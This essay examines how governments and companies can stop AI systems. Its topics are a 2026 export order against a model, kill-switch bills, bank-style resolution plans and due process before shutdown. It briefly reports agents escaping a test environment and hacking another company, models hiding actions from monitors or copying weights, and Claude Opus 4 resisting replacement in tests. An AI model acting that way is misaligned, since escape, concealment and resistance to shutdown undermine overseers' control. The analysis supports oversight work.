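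In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models before release, to report serious ways around its safeguards quickly, and to supply staff and computing power for government testing. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the removal of the license requirement to security commitments.

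These terms were negotiated, since no statute set the conditions for restarting a model. Soon after the order arrived, and before these terms existed, one person familiar with it described it to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew it a week later, so the courts may never decide whether it was lawful.

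### Powers over particular uses

Other agencies can stop an AI system if it does something they already regulate. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives several examples. California's motor vehicle department suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after its flight control software contributed to two fatal crashes. Courts can also stop a system, as when a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro.

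The Federal Trade Commission has even ordered a company to delete its AI models. Everalbum, a photo storage company, had trained facial recognition models on its customers' pictures without proper consent. In 2021 the commission ordered it to delete any model it had developed even partly from that data, and to swear under penalty of perjury that it had done so. An outsider would struggle to check this, because weights are quick to copy and a model may be hard to recognize after further training.

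None of these powers would have been much use in June, because a general-purpose model doesn't operate under a driving permit, and the concern was what people might do with the model, not how Anthropic had obtained its data.

### How often does anything stop a harmful AI system?

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, tried to measure this using the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses. He used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his categories. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then each classified the other 1,400 independently. He settled their disagreements under rules he had fixed before applying them to the full set, and left out 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

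In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 break down as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from an agency or other executive body | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical cutoff | 32 |

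The 80 percent figure overstates the problem, because Perez did not count a withdrawal as a stop if it came after the harm was complete. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child in a shopping mall and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez counted the incident as having no stop. The database also probably misses many systems that someone quietly stopped before they did damage.

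In 632 of the 972 cases, he judged that a stop was possible but that something needed for it was missing. In 506 of these, someone could have stopped the system, but nobody had the legal authority to do it or to make others do it. In the other 126, the missing element was technical. This split depends heavily on a decision to classify deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. It also reverses for agentic systems, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. For these, the missing element was technical in 30 cases and legal in 5.

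The numbers for agentic systems are small, and the two models agreed less often about a system's autonomy than about what had stopped it. When Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, most of them difficult, he changed 5. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a new legal power would be enough to stop the systems that worry people most.

### Six places to halt an agent

An agent usually consists of a model and a separate program that sends the model's instructions to other software. Different companies may run the two, so Perez identifies six places where someone could intervene:

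| Where | Who usually controls it | What a halt there leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model's provider | Instructions already sent may still take effect |
| The program's connections to tools and services | The company using the agent | Other connections stay open |
| The server running the program | That company or a cloud provider | The program can start again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The model's provider | The program keeps running, with tasks in progress |
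| The processors | A chip maker or regulator | Export controls govern who can buy chips, not what they run |
| The power supply | A utility or data center | Changes already made elsewhere, and possibly damaged logs |

None of these halts can reverse a payment or recall an email. Stopping an agent completely may require several companies to act together, and Perez found no law that provides for this. No law in force covers the servers, the processors or the power supply.

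He also examined forty statutes, standards and company policies on AI, and found only seven with a binding requirement to stop something. They come from the European Union, China (two), South Korea (two), Vietnam and California, and some are not yet in force. Most apply to a service or a particular use of it. California's, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's license if the customer removes the system's ability to label AI-generated content.

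Only three of the laws provide for stopping a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, one of the Korean laws and Vietnam's. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Vietnam's law lets authorities require a temporary suspension after a serious incident, and separately requires developers and providers to act.

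### The European stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to let a human overseer interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state, and stopping an agent halfway through moving money between two accounts might be worse than letting it finish.

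The stop button is for the company using the AI system. Article 26 of the EU AI Act also requires that company to suspend use when it has reason to think the system may present a risk. Perez objects that no public authority can press the button or order anyone else to press it.

Officials do have a slower route. If a high-risk system breaks the rules and presents a risk, the national authority must require the operator to fix, withdraw or recall it by a deadline of at most fifteen working days. The Act defines a recall to include disabling a system already in use, so an authority can force a stop indirectly. The European Commission can also make the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power is the closest European counterpart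 to what Commerce did in June, but it comes from a published statute written for AI.

### OpenAI's halt system

In his October survey, Perez found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI allowed for delaying or withholding a model, but not for halting one already running. OpenAI has since described a system that can halt models running in its research. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out safeguards for three stages: research, internal use and release to customers. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including training and testing jobs. The system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

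Control Room is built to stop the models' output if Control Room itself fails. This is safer, because a fault could otherwise leave the models running with nobody able to halt them, but it also means a fault could interrupt a lot of harmless research.

The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to intervene, so they exclude the time needed to notice a problem. OpenAI gives the figure for its research systems, not for the services it sells to the public. The company makes the decision to intervene, since no American statute lets an official order it to use the system.

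### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), U.S. House bill H.R. 9917, would create such a power. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, on 23 July 2026. Lieu's office complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the Commerce Department had been forced to use export law "awkwardly" in June. Perez calls the bill the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

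It would apply to a company that operates a covered AI system, offers it to others through an online service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would have to update these definitions every year. They seem to leave out models that a company uses only internally. They also fit poorly when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers.

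Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, as well as milder steps, such as slowing a system or moving the work that depends on it to a backup. The bill does not repeat the duty to consider critical infrastructure for emergency orders, which need only be proportionate to the incident.

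Before giving an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
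- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Bank supervisors can act when a bank is likely to fail, but the Secretary would have to wait until one of the four incidents had occurred. Three of them need not involve any harm and could serve as early warnings, so this difference matters less than it might seem. The second does involve harm to people, so acting on it would be too late to protect them.

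Lieu's office said that the bill addressed the problems behind two recent incidents, but it is doubtful whether it would have authorized an order in either. In June, people found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Nobody had reported deaths or large losses, and the model was not pursuing a goal of its own. In July, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that the agents used an unreleased OpenAI model, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. The Secretary could argue that the test ended when the agents left the test environment. But Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. Until then, the Secretary would not have known which company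 to give the order to.

### After an order

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, so the bill provides for shutdown rather than deletion. Preserving the weights keeps evidence of what went wrong and makes a mistaken order easier to reverse. The company would also have to notify operators and users of the order as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. The Secretary would have to verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or similar means, and report to Congress.

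The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. As with a bank closure, a court would review the decision only after it took effect.

The bill does not specify how closely the judges should examine the Secretary's reasons, and it sets no deadline for their decision. It gives customers no way to ask the Secretary to reconsider, although they might lose more from a shutdown than the developer would. It also does not specify when an order ends or what a company must prove before restarting, so the terms would probably depend on negotiation, as they did in June.

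Ordinary violations could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. In both cases the Secretary would first have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The higher penalty would ruin a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. But a company with more than $7.3 billion a year in AI revenue takes in more than $20 million a day, so it could in principle pay the penalty and keep a profitable system running. The Attorney General could then ask a court to order the company to comply, and it would be harder for the company to keep the system running by paying penalties once a judge had ordered it to stop.

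AI safety groups have endorsed the bill. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposed it. The bill went to a U.S. House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and the House's official record shows only the version introduced in July.

### S.B. 1047 and the bills of December 2026

California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", but it did not empower an official to order one. In some ways it covered more than the federal bill. A full shutdown would have stopped a model's training and every modified version under the developer's control, and operators of computing clusters would have needed a similar capability. Developers would also have had to describe in advance the conditions under which they would carry out a shutdown, and take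 account of possible disruption to critical infrastructure.

The two bills would work better together. S.B. 1047 would have made companies decide beforehand when to stop, which is useful if they notice a problem before the government does. The federal bill covers companies that know they should stop but do not want to. Another failed California bill, on companion chatbots, dealt with restarting. If a user expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot could not have resumed the conversation until a human moderator had reviewed the case.

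*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI news site Transformer, describes three larger proposals before Congress in early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months. A license or approval requirement could have settled the argument over Fable 5 before its release, but it would have helped less with the July incident, which involved a model OpenAI was still testing.

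## What would a resolution plan for an AI system contain?

Several proposals for AI borrow from bank resolution, some to stop a dangerous model safely and others to keep a bankrupt company's models running.

### Plans for stopping a dangerous model

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) translates six parts of Basel III, the international bank rules written after the 2008 crisis, into rules for AI labs. Living wills become "AI retirement and emergency shutdown plans", in which a lab commits in advance to how it would interrupt or retire a dangerous model. Mehta expects such plans to expose hidden dependencies before a crisis. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy contained commitments to pause or halt, but a 2026 rewrite replaced them with safety roadmaps and risk reports. Mehta thinks this change makes a formal plan more necessary.

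The proposal does not list the contents of a shutdown plan, and it covers only models that labs use internally. Stopping such a model can still affect people outside the lab. In one of Mehta's examples, about 400 researchers at a lab use an agent that can also write to the lab's software build system, which the lab's products depend on.

The same example shows how a regulator could restrict a model before anyone has to stop it, much as prompt corrective action restricts a bank whose capital is shrinking. One measure of the damage a model could do multiplies the computing power used to train it by two numbers between 0 and 1, for its autonomy and its reach. With invented figures, the agent scores

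(3 × 10²⁶) × 0.70 × 0.15 ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁵

The agent's initial score is below 5 × 10²⁵, where the strictest tier starts. Because the lab has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, the regulator uses the top of the estimated range for both numbers, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the score to about 6.4 × 10²⁵ and puts the agent in the strictest tier. The agent also fails that tier's standards for testing and for consistent behavior under pressure. The lab then has to suspend the agent's access to the software system until an independent audit, and can't give it more users or tools.

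Bank supervisors can check a capital ratio against a balance sheet, but scoring an AI system's autonomy and reach takes judgment. Mehta concedes that such scores could give false assurance, and wants to test them in exercises before anyone relies on them.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) draws on cybersecurity instead of banking and deals with models that outside customers use. It describes responses ranging from blocking particular users or limiting the number of answers per hour to withdrawing the model or destroying it. In one scenario, a company discovers that people are misusing its model and cuts the number of requests customers can make, except for customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. None of these measures works once a developer has published the model's weights.

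OpenAI took a milder measure of this kind in 2026, when it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. According to Perez, the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments.

### Plans for a bankrupt company

In *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, the think tank New Consensus proposes a law for AI companies whose services hospitals, banks or government agencies could not quickly replace. If such a company became insolvent, a new agency called FDIC-Tech could seize it, remove its managers and run it as a "bridge entity". The company would never return to private owners. A failed AI lab would become a public research institute, and a failed data center operator would become a public utility.

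Taxes on AI chips and large training runs, along with premiums from the companies, would cover the cost. This funding has the same weakness as the industry charges under Title II, since New Consensus itself expects an AI bubble to burst, which could ruin several companies at once.

New Consensus contrasts its "conversion planning" with living wills, which it describes as plans for a company's death. That is a little unfair, since much of a living will is about keeping critical operations going. Conversion planning would require similar practical preparations. Companies would have to keep detailed technical documentation, deposit their code with a third party, and plan how to maintain the connections that important customers rely on.

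FDIC-Tech could also forbid a failing company from deleting its weights or data. Its orders would override company policies and contracts that require deletion on insolvency, including what New Consensus calls contractual "kill switches". Even models trained on illegally obtained data could be kept in "sanitized" form, although the Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete such models.

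An order to preserve a model's weights is compatible with shutting the model down, but the duty to maintain service is harder to reconcile with a shutdown. New Consensus wants its public institutes to meet the highest safety standards, but does not explain how the agency would stop a dangerous model that hospitals relied on.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) also proposes that the government take over AI labs that fail financially, running the research as national labs and the data centers as utilities. But it describes the leading models as largely interchangeable, with free competitors only a few months behind. If this is right, many customers could switch to another provider, and there would be less need for a public rescue.

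Opponents of public rescues prefer ordinary bankruptcy. Luckey (2026) reported in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* that Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters unveiled a nonbinding resolution on 28 October 2026 calling for insolvent AI companies to reorganize or liquidate under existing law, and for any public help to go to households and workers. *No More Bailouts*, from PERI, an economics institute at the University of Massachusetts, also argues that failing AI companies and their creditors should go through bankruptcy without public money. Bankruptcy protects taxpayers better than a rescue, but a hospital using the company's model would have to find its own replacement if the model stopped.

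### Why one plan is not enough

Officials close a bank so that someone else can continue its services, but an order to stop a dangerous model is meant to end the service, so a receiver who kept the model running under new management would defeat the order's purpose. The company behind the model may be financially sound, and the model's weights survive unless someone deletes them.

What officials should do therefore depends on both the company's finances and the model's conduct:

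| | The model is safe to run | The model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| The company can pay its debts | Nothing | Stop the model, help its users switch, and leave the company in business |
| The company cannot pay its debts | Keep the model running until a buyer takes over or its users have moved | Stop the model, and prevent creditors from selling the weights to someone who would restart it |

An AI system can prove dangerous at the same time as its developer becomes insolvent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a sudden liability of about $20 billion, such as might follow a disaster, would bankrupt many AI start-ups, including Anthropic, which it valued at about $60 billion. That figure is badly out of date, since by June 2026 there was talk of trillion-dollar valuations for Anthropic and OpenAI, but smaller labs are still exposed. In such a bankruptcy, the victims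 would be among the creditors, so they would have a financial interest in selling the model that harmed them for as much as possible.

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes giving some AI systems a limited legal status that would let them run a business. A system that broke criminal law or suffered a serious security breach would lose its autonomy immediately. One that persistently earned too little to cover its costs would face an investigation before it could be suspended. If the arrangement ended, a holding company would take direct control, disclose what the system had done, distribute the remaining assets and publish the reasons.

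### What would bankruptcy do with the weights?

In an ordinary bankruptcy, nearly everything the company owns goes into a pool called the estate, probably including the weights of any model it trained itself. But the law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), warns that AI assets are often bound up with code, data and cloud services that belong to others, so it may be hard to tell what the company owns.

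In Chapter 11, the company's managers would usually keep the model running while they negotiated with creditors. In Chapter 7, the company would normally stop operating and a trustee would sell its assets. Under either chapter, the court can approve a sale "free and clear" of earlier debts and claims, so a buyer could acquire the weights without the company's debts. Schneier and Sanders note that leading models lose much of their value within months as newer ones appear, so a trustee would have good reason to sell quickly.

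Licenses could complicate the sale. A bankrupt company can usually transfer a valuable contract to a buyer even if the contract forbids it. Courts have made an exception for some non-exclusive licenses of intellectual property, which the company can't transfer without the owner's consent. In several parts of the country, including Delaware and California, the company may not even be able to keep such a license for its own use. A buyer might therefore get the weights without the right to use some of the software needed to run them. The FDIC can transfer a failed bank's contracts without anyone's consent, and a receiver for AI companies would probably need a similar power.

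There are almost no precedents. Morgan Lewis mentions the 2025 bankruptcy of Builder.ai, but that case mostly concerned alleged fraud and exaggerated claims about the company's AI.

Bankruptcy law is designed to pay creditors, but the highest bidder for a dangerous model may be the wrong owner. New Consensus warns that a foreign rival could buy weights cheaply, and proposes an automatic government foreign-investment review of such sales. An American buyer could also restart a model that officials had stopped. Governments can generally keep enforcing safety laws against a bankrupt company, but it is less clear that an order addressed to the old company would bind a buyer. A shutdown order would be safer if it applied to the weights, whoever owned them.

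### A plan for one model

Suppose a solvent company sells access to a model. A hospital group uses an agent based on the model to schedule operations, rooms and staff, and a card company uses the model to spot fraudulent payments. The model has begun to hide some of its actions from its monitors, and an official orders the company to stop running the model.

The provider can't plan for this alone, because it may not know everything its customers use the model for. The hospital and the card company each need a plan that fits together with the provider's. Between them, the plans need eight parts:

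| Part | Counterpart for a bank |
|---|---|
| Dependency map | The map of critical operations and what they rely on |
| Substitute model or manual procedure | A buyer or bridge bank, though these continue the old business instead of replacing it |
| List of who holds credentials | Only partial: the receiver takes over the directors' powers and the bank's systems |
| Order of steps | The FDIC's closing manual |
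| Custody of weights and logs | The bank's records correspond to the logs; none for the weights |
| Notice to users | Notices on the doors and online once the bank has closed |
| Conditions for restart | None |
| Rehearsal | Tests of how fast a bank can fill a data room |

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) gives British financial firms a method for making the dependency map. A firm starts with its important services and looks for every AI component behind them, including those inside products it has bought. The card company might find that a supplier's identity checks use the same model. The firm then sorts the components by what would happen without them. A component is substitutable if another model could take over in reasonable time, degradable if the service could continue in a reduced form, perhaps by hand, and irreducible if the service would stop.

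The hospital's scheduling is degradable if staff can work from the last saved schedule and add patients by hand. The card company could go back to the fixed rules it used before the model, but only if it has maintained them. Shelby gives the example of a payments firm whose monitoring has become irreducible because it shut down its old rules.

The card company also needs enough people to review payments when it falls back on its old rules. Suppose it handles a million payments a day and the model refers 0.5 percent of them, or 5,000, to human reviewers. The old rules are cruder and refer 2 percent, or 20,000. If a reviewer can handle 200 cases a day, the company needs 100 reviewers instead of 25. Without the extra 75, it has to delay thousands of honest payments or let more fraud through. In Shelby's words, a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". The AI Kill Switch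 Act would have officials consider backups when writing its detailed rules, and those rules would need to cover details like staffing.

Another provider's model might do better than the old rules, but it could have the same fault. Mehta points out that a way around one lab's safeguards may also work on similar systems at other labs. For services as important as these two, it seems wise to keep a fallback that does not use AI.

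The third part of the plan deals with credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let the agent change the hospital's records. When the provider stops the model, the program that carried out its instructions may keep running with its keys still valid. Somebody at the hospital has to cancel them, so the plan should name at least two people who can do it at any hour. Shelby recommends credentials that expire quickly and give access to very little. If each key lasts an hour, a forgotten one will stop working within the hour.

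A list of the people who can switch off an important model would also interest an attacker or an overbearing government. Mehta worries that a regulator could misuse the information labs give it, and suggests legal limits on how that information is used, review by judges, and an expiry date for the regulator's powers.

The order of steps depends on how long officials can wait. If they can wait a few hours, the card company switches to its old rules and tests them on known frauds. Hospital staff save the schedule and finish or undo any half-made changes. Both then cancel the agent's and the model's credentials, and the provider stops the model last. In an emergency, the provider stops the model first. The card company has to approve or refuse a payment almost instantly, so its system must switch to the old rules automatically. The hospital can probably manage for the rest of the day with the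 schedule it saved an hour earlier.

Next, the provider has to secure the weights. It needs a list of every copy, including backups and versions adapted for particular customers, and access controls that no single employee can bypass. Investigators will need all the logs held by the provider, the hospital and the card company to work out what the model was hiding. These logs contain medical and payment details, so the plan should specify who may read them. Deleting the weights would prevent anyone from restarting or stealing the model, but it would also destroy evidence. Bank closures offer no guidance on this choice, because a closed bank cannot be copied and reopened elsewhere.

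The FDIC keeps a planned closure quiet, but the hospital needs as much warning as it can get. Early warning is also risky, because people may rush to misuse the model while they still can, and a model that hides its actions might learn of the plan if it can read the staff's email. The provider could phone the hospital and the card company first and tell everyone else once the model has stopped. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest contacting safety-critical customers directly. They also want contracts to allow sudden restrictions, which would make the provider less likely to hesitate for fear of a lawsuit.

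Banking has no real counterpart to restart conditions, because a closed bank does not normally reopen as the same company. In June 2026 Anthropic had to negotiate the terms for restarting its models after they were already offline. A plan could set the terms in advance, requiring the provider to find the cause, correct it, and have outsiders test the result before an official lifts the order. The provider's own tests should count for less, as in Mehta's scheme, where 1,200 hours of testing by a lab's own team count as 360 because the team is not independent. The card company could then run the model alongside its old rules for a few weeks, without letting the model block payments, and compare the two sets of decisions. The plan should also set a date by which the provider must meet the conditions or retire the model for good.

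The last part of the plan is rehearsal. In 2023, the routines the FDIC had practiced proved more useful than the written plans, on which Zhang says banks and regulators had spent countless hours. AI companies are also making contingency plans, but the ones described in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) are for public anger, and would not help a hospital do its scheduling if its AI system were shut down.

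The card company could turn the model off for an hour at a quiet time each month and count the frauds it misses. The hospital could schedule one ward by hand for a day. These exercises cost money and cause some disruption, but they are the surest way to find out whether a fallback still exists. The people who used to schedule operations by hand may have left years ago. Shelby argues that the hospital then has no fallback, even if its plan lists one.

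## Would an AI system with legal rights be owed a hearing before shutdown?

Legal personality would not by itself entitle an AI system to a hearing before shutdown. A bank is a legal person that can own property and go to court, yet American officials can close it first and let it challenge the closure afterward.

The bank cases prove no more than that, and they don't show that officials may treat every legal person this way. Human beings are legal persons too, and the government has to offer them a trial before it can punish them for a crime. In *Fahey*, the Madison case and the cases on compensation, the judges relied on particular features of banks:

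- A bank needs a charter and lives under constant supervision, so its owners know the risk and its managers can dispute the examiners' findings before a closure.
- The owners lose property, and money can in principle make up for that.
- News of a hearing could start a run.
- The bank can go to court afterwards.

Only some of this carries over to AI. Developers need no charter to run a model, and no agency examines them the way the OCC examined Madison's loans. When the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its models in June 2026, it did not have years of examiners' reports to support the demand. A licensing law would make AI more like banking in this respect.

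A hearing about a bank does harm by frightening depositors, whereas the main risk of a hearing about an AI system is that the system keeps running in the meantime. A model that hides its actions might use the time to copy its weights elsewhere. Stopping the model removes most of that danger, so officials have good reason to stop it first but little excuse to skip a hearing on what happens next.

Review after a shutdown only works if someone asks for it. The directors of a closed bank can still hire lawyers, but a suspended AI system can't do anything, so it would need a person with authority to sue on its behalf, as a guardian does for a child.

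### The developer, the users and the system

For now, the developer has the strongest claim to a hearing. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply the three-part test from *Mathews* to a future licensing scheme for AI models. They think the developer's interest would come mostly from the model's commercial value, but that the developer would also need a legal entitlement to run the model. They take this requirement from a 1972 Supreme Court case about a teacher whose university did not renew his one-year contract. He had no entitlement to a second year, so the university owed him no hearing. By the same logic, a developer has a weaker claim when its license expires than when officials cancel it. Mark and Scher suggest that policymakers let licenses lapse unless developers renew them.

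Officials may have to hold a hearing before they cancel a license early. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia suspended the licenses of uninsured drivers after an accident without considering whether they were likely to be at fault. The Supreme Court ruled that the state had to consider this before suspending a license. But the Court has let officials act without a prior hearing in emergencies, for example to seize spoiled food, and Mark and Scher expect the same for a model that poses an imminent danger. An AI regulator would probably need evidence of an emergency each time it skipped the prior hearing, whereas bank supervisors routinely close banks without one.

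Developers might also object that a shutdown order violates the First Amendment. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Their main precedent is a 1990s dispute over export licenses for an encryption program. The trial court treated software as speech, but by their account the appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version of a program that only machines read. Weights are similar in that only machines read them. The case binds no court today, so the question is open.

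The First Amendment probably also covers text that people write with a model's help. A ban on releasing the model could then count as a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech in advance. Mark and Scher still expect courts to accept a licensing scheme if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and requires the government to justify each refusal. The June letter to Anthropic rested on no published standards, so it would probably not have met the requirement for clear standards.

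Users have an interest in a model but usually a weaker legal claim. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then brought it back after some paying customers said they needed more time and preferred the older model. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT the next month. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how some of the model's admirers reacted. OpenAI owed these users no hearing because the Constitution's due process rules bind the government, not private companies.

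If the government ordered the shutdown, users with contracts could say that it had taken something from them. But a popular model has millions of users, and the government could not hold a hearing for each one. It could notify them and let a few that depend heavily on the model, such as hospitals, explain what would happen without it.

AI systems have no legal rights of their own today, and Mark and Scher don't expect the First Amendment to treat a language model as a speaker in its own right. If a legislature did grant AI systems rights, what they were owed before a shutdown would depend on why it had granted them. If it let systems own assets so that people they harmed could sue them, a system would have much the same interests as a company, and the bank cases would be a fair guide. If it granted rights because systems could suffer, money might not remedy a wrongful shutdown at all, and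 the bank cases would offer much less support for shutting a system down before a hearing.

### Suspension, retraining and deletion

An official who wants to deal with a dangerous model can suspend it, have it retrained or have it deleted. A mistake costs each party something different:

| | The developer loses | Users lose | A system with interests of its own might lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Revenue and customers | The service, for a time | Time |
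| Retraining | The product as it was | A model they had learned to work with | Its character or goals |
| Deletion | The model | Any chance of getting it back | Everything |

Under the *Mathews* test, suspension is the easiest to justify without a prior hearing. Suppose a model earns its developer $10 million a day, a hearing takes 14 days, and officials are wrong 10 percent of the time without a hearing and 5 percent with one. If they suspend first and hold the hearing while the model is offline, the developer loses $140 million in the 5 percent of cases in which a prior hearing would have prevented the mistake, an average of $7 million per suspension.

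Holding the hearing first saves that $7 million but leaves a possibly dangerous model running for two more weeks. If the delay raises the chance of a $1 billion disaster by more than 0.7 percentage points, it costs more than it saves. Counting the users' losses would raise the threshold, perhaps to 1 or 2 points. The added risk might well exceed that for a model that has started hiding its actions from its monitors, but probably not for one that writes bad legal advice.

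Retraining is less urgent, because the model can stay offline while people argue about it. As introduced, a bill in the Tennessee General Assembly (2026) would let a court order a company to stop running an AI system until it had corrected the violation, and to retrain the system. That order makes sense, provided the judge hears the company on the retraining as well as the suspension. Retraining may fail to fix the fault or may cause new ones, and the developer can undo it only if it has kept a copy of the old weights. Overwriting the only copy in effect deletes the earlier version.

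If the system had interests of its own, there would be another reason to hear it before retraining, because its testimony afterwards would be unreliable. A retrained model that said it was content with the change might be right, or it might say so only because of the training.

The case for a prior hearing is strongest for deletion, because a mistaken deletion is permanent. If the model is already offline, waiting another two weeks means little more than storing it and accepting some risk of theft. New York's new rules on chatbots that talk to children roughly follow this approach of holding a hearing before deletion. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reported that penalties could include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data. The state's attorney general has to sue for these penalties, so the company can normally defend itself in court before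 anything is destroyed.

However, American law does not quite guarantee that. In the spoiled food case of 1908, a Chicago cold-storage company argued that its poultry would keep long enough for a hearing. The Supreme Court still held that the city could destroy the poultry first and leave the owner to sue afterward. The decision is much older than the *Mathews* test, and a court today would probably ask why storage was not good enough. But an official determined to delete a model before a hearing would cite it.

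### Do saved weights make a shutdown reversible?

Shutting down a model is reversible in a narrow sense, because the same model can run again years later if its weights survive intact. Fable 5 came back less than three weeks after the June order, whereas a bank that has lost its customers and staff over a weekend can't simply reopen.

But the weights are only part of what a shutdown interrupts. They don't contain the notes and files that an agent has saved elsewhere, or its unfinished tasks. Preserving them doesn't bring back customers who have moved to a competitor, and there may be no demand for a leading model after a year in storage. The developer also has to keep software and hardware that can run the model. A preservation order would be more useful if it also covered the agent's stored memory and the supporting software.

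It is harder to judge how much preservation would benefit a system with interests of its own. If the model's ability to continue is what matters, saving its weights makes the shutdown a long pause rather than an end. If a particular conversation or running copy matters, the saved weights may restore something very similar, but not the one that stopped. And if the model has experiences only while it runs, it has none, good or bad, while its weights are in storage. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on digital minds, also considers preservation a good precedent but doubts that it directly benefits the model much.

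Anthropic has made the most specific promises. Its November 2025 *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* pledged to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of any it used significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, welcomed the pledge in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* as more than he had seen from any other lab.

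Anthropic gave several reasons for keeping the weights of old models, including safety and the models' value to users and researchers. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and sometimes misbehaved when it had no other way to prevent the replacement. A model that expects its developer to keep its weights may have less reason to resist a shutdown. Anthropic also considered it possible, though speculative, that its models have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

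Anthropic's document describing the character it wants Claude to have makes an exception to this promise for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights. The promise therefore keeps the company from routinely deleting a model, but it doesn't protect the model from a government deletion order. Anthropic also says it will try to preserve the weights if it ceases to exist, but in a bankruptcy the decision might belong to a trustee.

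Anthropic also interviews models before it retires them. This is the closest thing any AI system currently has to a hearing, but it falls well short of one. Mark and Scher list notice, a hearing and an impartial decision maker as the basic elements of due process. The model learns of its retirement and can comment on it, but the company makes the decision and does not promise to act on what the model wants. In a trial of the process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about retiring and asked for more support for users who would miss it.

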